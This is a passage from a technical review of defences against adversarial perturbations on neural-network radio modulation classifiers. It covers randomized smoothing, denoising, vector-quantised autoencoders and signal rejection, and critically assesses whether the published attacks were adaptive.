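At its best setting, the defence classifies only about half of the signals, with 89.99% accuracy, so it correctly identifies about 45% of all signals. The undefended network still identified roughly 40% or more under this attack. Bahramali and colleagues conclude that the defence is impractical, which is right for a communication link that has to decode everything. It might still suit spectrum monitoring, if fewer but more reliable classifications are acceptable.

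The first row of the table has the same figure for accuracy and for signals answered, which looks like a copying error. The abstentions may also have little to do with smoothing. With $\sigma=0.0001$, the added noise is at least 25 dB weaker than the noise already present in a signal at 10 dB SNR, so the copies should nearly always get the same label and the receiver should nearly always answer. Something else probably varied between the copies. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, would have this effect if it stayed on during testing.

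Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, did compute radii on RML2016.10a, using 10,000 copies, 99.9% confidence and $\sigma=0.001$. With that many copies the radius cannot exceed $3.2\sigma$, or 0.0032. Depending on the scaling of the signals, this is an SPR of 30 or 50 dB. (The paper also calls 0.001 a variance, which would make the radius 32 times larger.)

One trial combined added noise with a low-pass filter, because most of a clean signal's energy lies at low frequencies while FGSM and PGD perturbations spread over the whole band. If the noise is added before the filter, the filter counts as part of the classifier $f$ and the certificate is unchanged. If the filter comes first, the certified radius must be divided by the filter's largest gain. Filtering and noise together raised accuracy by about 19% under FGSM and 18% under PGD.

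For ten of the eleven modulations, the filter weakens the perturbation by an average of only 1.3 dB more than the signal. For the other, AM-SSB, it removes far more signal than perturbation. A 1.3 dB change in SPR seems unlikely to explain the whole gain. Some of the gain may arise because the experimenters computed the perturbations without the filter, though the paper does not specify whether they did. The filter is linear and easy to differentiate through, so an attacker could keep the perturbation within the low frequencies that pass.

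Networks with adversarial training had lower certified accuracy than those with smoothing. This is to be expected, since certified accuracy depends on consistent answers across noisy copies of a signal, and the adversarially trained networks had apparently not trained on Gaussian noise. According to the abstract, filtering beats plain smoothing, but the discussion of results ranks plain smoothing first.

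### Predicting the clean signal

The denoiser of Liu and colleagues, which did better than adversarial training on RML2018.01a, is a small transformer that cuts each signal into 64 segments. They trained it by flow matching, a method from image generation. A training example mixes a clean signal $x$ with Gaussian noise $n$:

$$x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,n,\qquad 0\le t\le1.$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the signal. As $t$ increases, the mixture moves at the velocity $v=x-n=(x-x_t)/(1-t)$. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs an estimate $\hat x$ of the clean signal, which implies a velocity $(\hat x-x_t)/(1-t)$. Training reduces the squared error in velocity:

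$$\left\|\frac{\hat x-x_t}{1-t}-\frac{x-x_t}{1-t}\right\|^2=\frac{\|\hat x-x\|^2}{(1-t)^2}.$$

So the network learns to predict the clean signal, with far more weight on lightly corrupted examples (a factor of 11 at $t=0.7$ and 100 at $t=0.9$). "Clean" here means free of adversarial perturbations, as the signals already contain channel noise at an SNR of 10 dB.

The receiver passes each signal through the denoiser with a fixed value of $t$, called the start time, and classifies the output. The start time is in effect a guess at the strength of the corruption. If the signals have an average power of 1 per sample and the noise has unit variance in each I and Q value, a start time of 0.850 corresponds to noise 12 dB below the signal, and 0.900 to noise 16 dB below. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

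| Input | Start 0.700 | Start 0.800 | Start 0.850 | Start 0.900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.69 | 53.50 | 70.00 | 80.39 |
| PGD, limit 0.1 | 38.97 | 44.97 | 42.30 | 37.89 |
| PGD, limit 0.2 | 36.70 | 38.63 | 37.10 | 34.07 |
| MIM, limit 0.2 | 28.83 | 25.77 | 22.83 | 19.17 |
| AutoAttack, limit 0.1 | 32.33 | 41.00 | 46.73 | 49.30 |
| AutoAttack, limit 0.2 | 27.17 | 34.67 | 37.83 | 37.43 |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 34.22 | 50.46 | 60.12 | 71.50 |

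An early start time makes the network change the signal heavily, which removes more of a strong PGD perturbation but also destroys detail that the classifier needs. Liu and colleagues chose a start time of 0.850 by weighing clean accuracy against accuracy under attack. They apparently used attack examples to choose this setting, though not in training.

The attacks almost certainly targeted the classifier alone. Liu and colleagues define a perturbation as one that fools the recognition network and never mention gradients through the denoiser. The results also support this. AutoAttack includes two PGD variants, so it should lower accuracy at least about as much as PGD does. But at a limit of 0.1 and a start time of 0.850, accuracy is higher under AutoAttack (46.73%) than under PGD (42.30%). At a start time of 0.700, accuracy is higher under PGD than on clean signals, whereas a PGD attack on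 the whole system should lower it.

The ranking of the attacks is also consistent with perturbations that were made against the classifier alone and transferred to the combined system. MIM, which uses momentum to help its perturbations transfer, does the most damage at a limit of 0.2, while DeepFool, whose perturbations transfer poorly, does little. An adaptive attacker could run PGD on the denoiser and classifier together without special techniques, because the denoiser is a single differentiable pass with no randomness. Until someone tries this, the figures measure robustness only to an attacker who does not know about the denoiser.

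The saving in training time is more plausible. Training the denoiser took 1.21 GPU-hours, compared with 14.68 for adversarial training over the same 200 epochs. This twelvefold difference is about what one would expect from ten-step PGD. However, the denoiser adds a transformer pass for every signal the receiver classifies.

### Compressing the signal to a few codewords

Autoencoders are an older way to remove perturbations. An autoencoder passes its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it, so it has to discard detail. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training*, Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder on signals in four modulations and used the weights of its first half to initialise a classifier. The classifier was more resistant to FGSM, even when the attacker knew its final weights,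 but they plotted no results for stronger attacks.

Garuso, Kokalj-Filipovic and Kaasaragadda (2025), in *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space*, replaced the continuous middle layer with a discrete one. Their encoder turns 1,024 pairs of I and Q values into 64 vectors. A vector quantiser then replaces each vector with one of 128 learned codewords, usually a nearby one, and a decoder rebuilds the signal. Each codeword takes 7 bits, so the signal shrinks from 65,536 bits to 448, a factor of 146. A perturbation too small to change any codeword has no effect on the rebuilt signal.

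Garuso and colleagues tested compression on six kinds of simulated signal at high SNR, including 16PSK, 32QAM and OFDM. An undefended classifier identified all the clean signals correctly. Compression helped most against strong perturbations, with limits of 0.2 and above. At 0.3 under PGD, however, only binary frequency-shift keying was still classified correctly. This limit is extreme because it makes the perturbation stronger than the signal, whose values have a standard deviation of 0.25. The attacked signals also used codewords that clean signals of the same modulation rarely used, and the researchers hope to use this difference to detect attacks.

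The follow-up, *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026), puts the quantiser inside a classifier as well. Its training objective comes from the information bottleneck, which seeks a compressed representation $Z$ that keeps as much information as possible about the label $Y$ and as little as possible about the rest of the signal $X$. The objective is to maximise $I(Z;Y)-\beta I(Z;X)$, where $I$ is mutual information and $\beta$ sets how strongly extra detail is penalised. Exact mutual information is too hard to compute, so the network instead minimises a classification loss plus penalties that keep encoder outputs close to their codewords and the use of codewords close to uniform.

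The quantised classifier gets 99.47% of clean signals right, compared with 100% for the same design without a quantiser. Under PGD with a limit of 0.1, the quantised classifier scores about 90% and the unquantised one about 33%. The quantised autoencoder does slightly better as a separate preprocessor in front of the ordinary classifier, with over 95% accuracy under small and medium perturbations. A continuous autoencoder in the same position scores 54% under PGD at 0.1, so the discrete codewords appear to help.

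These are very strong perturbations. If the signals have the same scale as in 2025, a limit of 0.1 is an SPR of 8 dB. In the preprocessor test, the attack targets the classifier without the autoencoder, as in the denoising trials. Accuracy of 90% at that power would be remarkable, even with only six classes, if the attack took the autoencoder into account.

The attack on the quantised classifier does target the complete network, but useful gradients are hard to obtain. A small change in a vector usually leaves its codeword the same, so the derivative through the quantiser is zero or undefined almost everywhere, and the random choice of codewords adds noise. Training uses a smooth approximation instead, but Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic do not explain what the attacker used. PGD may have failed because the gradients were masked, as it did against the thresholding network on MNIST. An attacker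 could compute gradients as if the quantiser passed vectors through unchanged, average gradients over many random draws, or transfer perturbations from the ordinary classifier. If accuracy stayed near 90% under all three attacks, there would be much stronger evidence that the quantised classifier is robust.

### Refusing to classify

Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, let the receiver refuse suspicious signals using a method called neural rejection. It passes the features from the last layer of VT-CNN2 to a support vector machine (SVM), which scores each modulation by how close the features are to those of selected training signals. Features far from all of these get low scores, and the receiver rejects the signal if no score reaches a threshold. The method relies on the observation that an adversarial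 perturbation changes the features more with each layer, while random noise of the same power changes them much less.

Two changes to the training make VT-CNN2 less overconfident. The first, label smoothing, lowers the target for the correct modulation from 1 to about 0.91 and divides the remaining 0.09 among the other ten modulations. The second adds Gaussian noise to the training signals.

They set the threshold so that the receiver rejects 10% of the clean signals it would otherwise classify correctly. A rejection counts as an error on clean signals and as a success under attack, so a receiver that rejected everything would score 0% on clean signals and 100% under attack. The table gives accuracy by this measure, in per cent, on RML2016.10a signals at an SNR of 10 dB. The average covers the nine modulations the study lists.

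| Modulation | Undefended, 20 dB SPR | Rejection, 20 dB | Undefended, 10 dB SPR | Rejection, 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 1.9 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| BPSK | 64.4 | 65.5 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| PAM4 | 86.3 | 82.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 |
| 64QAM | 12.7 | 59.1 | 0.4 | 34.4 |
| AM-SSB | 16.5 | 98.5 | 0.1 | 59.2 |
| Average of nine | 42.7 | 73.8 | 6.8 | 31.9 |

Rejection raises the score a great deal on average, but it hardly helps for BPSK and slightly lowers the score for PAM4 at 20 dB. The scores combine correct answers and rejections, so the 98.5% for AM-SSB could consist mostly of rejected signals.

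In the paper's military scenario, the attacker is the transmitter, which tries to hide its modulation from an eavesdropper. Rejecting the signal leaves the modulation hidden, but it saves the eavesdropper from trying in vain to decode it.

The attack in this trial accounts for the defence by computing gradients through both VT-CNN2 and the SVM. It succeeds only if the signal gets a wrong label with a score above the threshold. But it takes only one step towards each wrong class, so it may miss perturbations that an iterative attack would find.

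Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification*, later ran PGD through the whole defence. They also replaced the noisy training signals with a form of adversarial training that adjusts the perturbation limit for each signal. At 20 dB SPR, this hybrid scored about 12% higher than the version with label smoothing and noise. Unlike the earlier version, the hybrid needs attack examples for training, and the comparison suggests that rejection works better with them.

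In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier defence by Sahay, Love and Brinton, which combined adversarial retraining with an autoencoder that flags signals it reconstructs poorly. Its designers had tested it only with attacks on the classifier. When Zhang and colleagues used an adaptive attack, extending PGD to evade the autoencoder too, the detector's accuracy was 10%.

The hybrid's accuracy on clean signals rises from 75.5% to 78.7% when the receiver is allowed to reject signals, which is puzzling because rejecting a clean signal should count as an error. Either the SVM is a better classifier than the layer it replaces, or the 78.7% leaves out the rejected signals. In the second case, with 10% rejected, the receiver would correctly identify only about 71% of all clean signals.

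### Adaptive testing, clean accuracy and cost

| Defence | Did the attack target the whole defence? | Clean accuracy | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Irrelevant within the certified radius | Falls as the noise rises | 20 to 10,000 classifier passes per signal |
| Denoising | Almost certainly not | 70.00% at the chosen start time | 1.21 GPU-hours of training, one more network pass per signal |
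| Quantised autoencoder | No | Near that of the classifier alone | One more network pass per signal |
| Quantised classifier | Yes, but gradients may have been masked | 99.47%, from 100% | A codeword search |
| Neural rejection | Yes, in one step | Rejects 10% of signals it would get right | An SVM |

The clean accuracies cannot be compared between rows because the denoiser was tested on 24 modulations at an SNR of 10 dB, while the quantised networks were tested on six kinds of signal with almost no noise. No study has tested all four defences on the same signals at the same SPR.

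Smoothing can also be combined with the other defences. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so $f$ could be a denoiser followed by a classifier, and the vote would still give a valid radius without anyone having to guess which attack to test. Liu and colleagues' network is well suited to this because it was trained on signals with Gaussian noise. The receiver would add noise to copies of the signal, denoise and classify each copy, and count the votes.

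But the radius would be small. Suppose the signals have an average power of 1 per sample, and the receiver adds the noise implied by a start time of 0.850, which is $\sigma=0.15/0.85\approx0.18$. If 99% of the copies agree, the radius is 0.41. A signal of 1,024 samples has a norm of 32, so the certificate holds only for perturbations with an SPR above 38 dB. Certifying at 20 dB would require a start time of about 0.42. The earliest start time Liu and colleagues tried was 0.700, where their classifier's accuracy on clean signals had already fallen to 37.69%.
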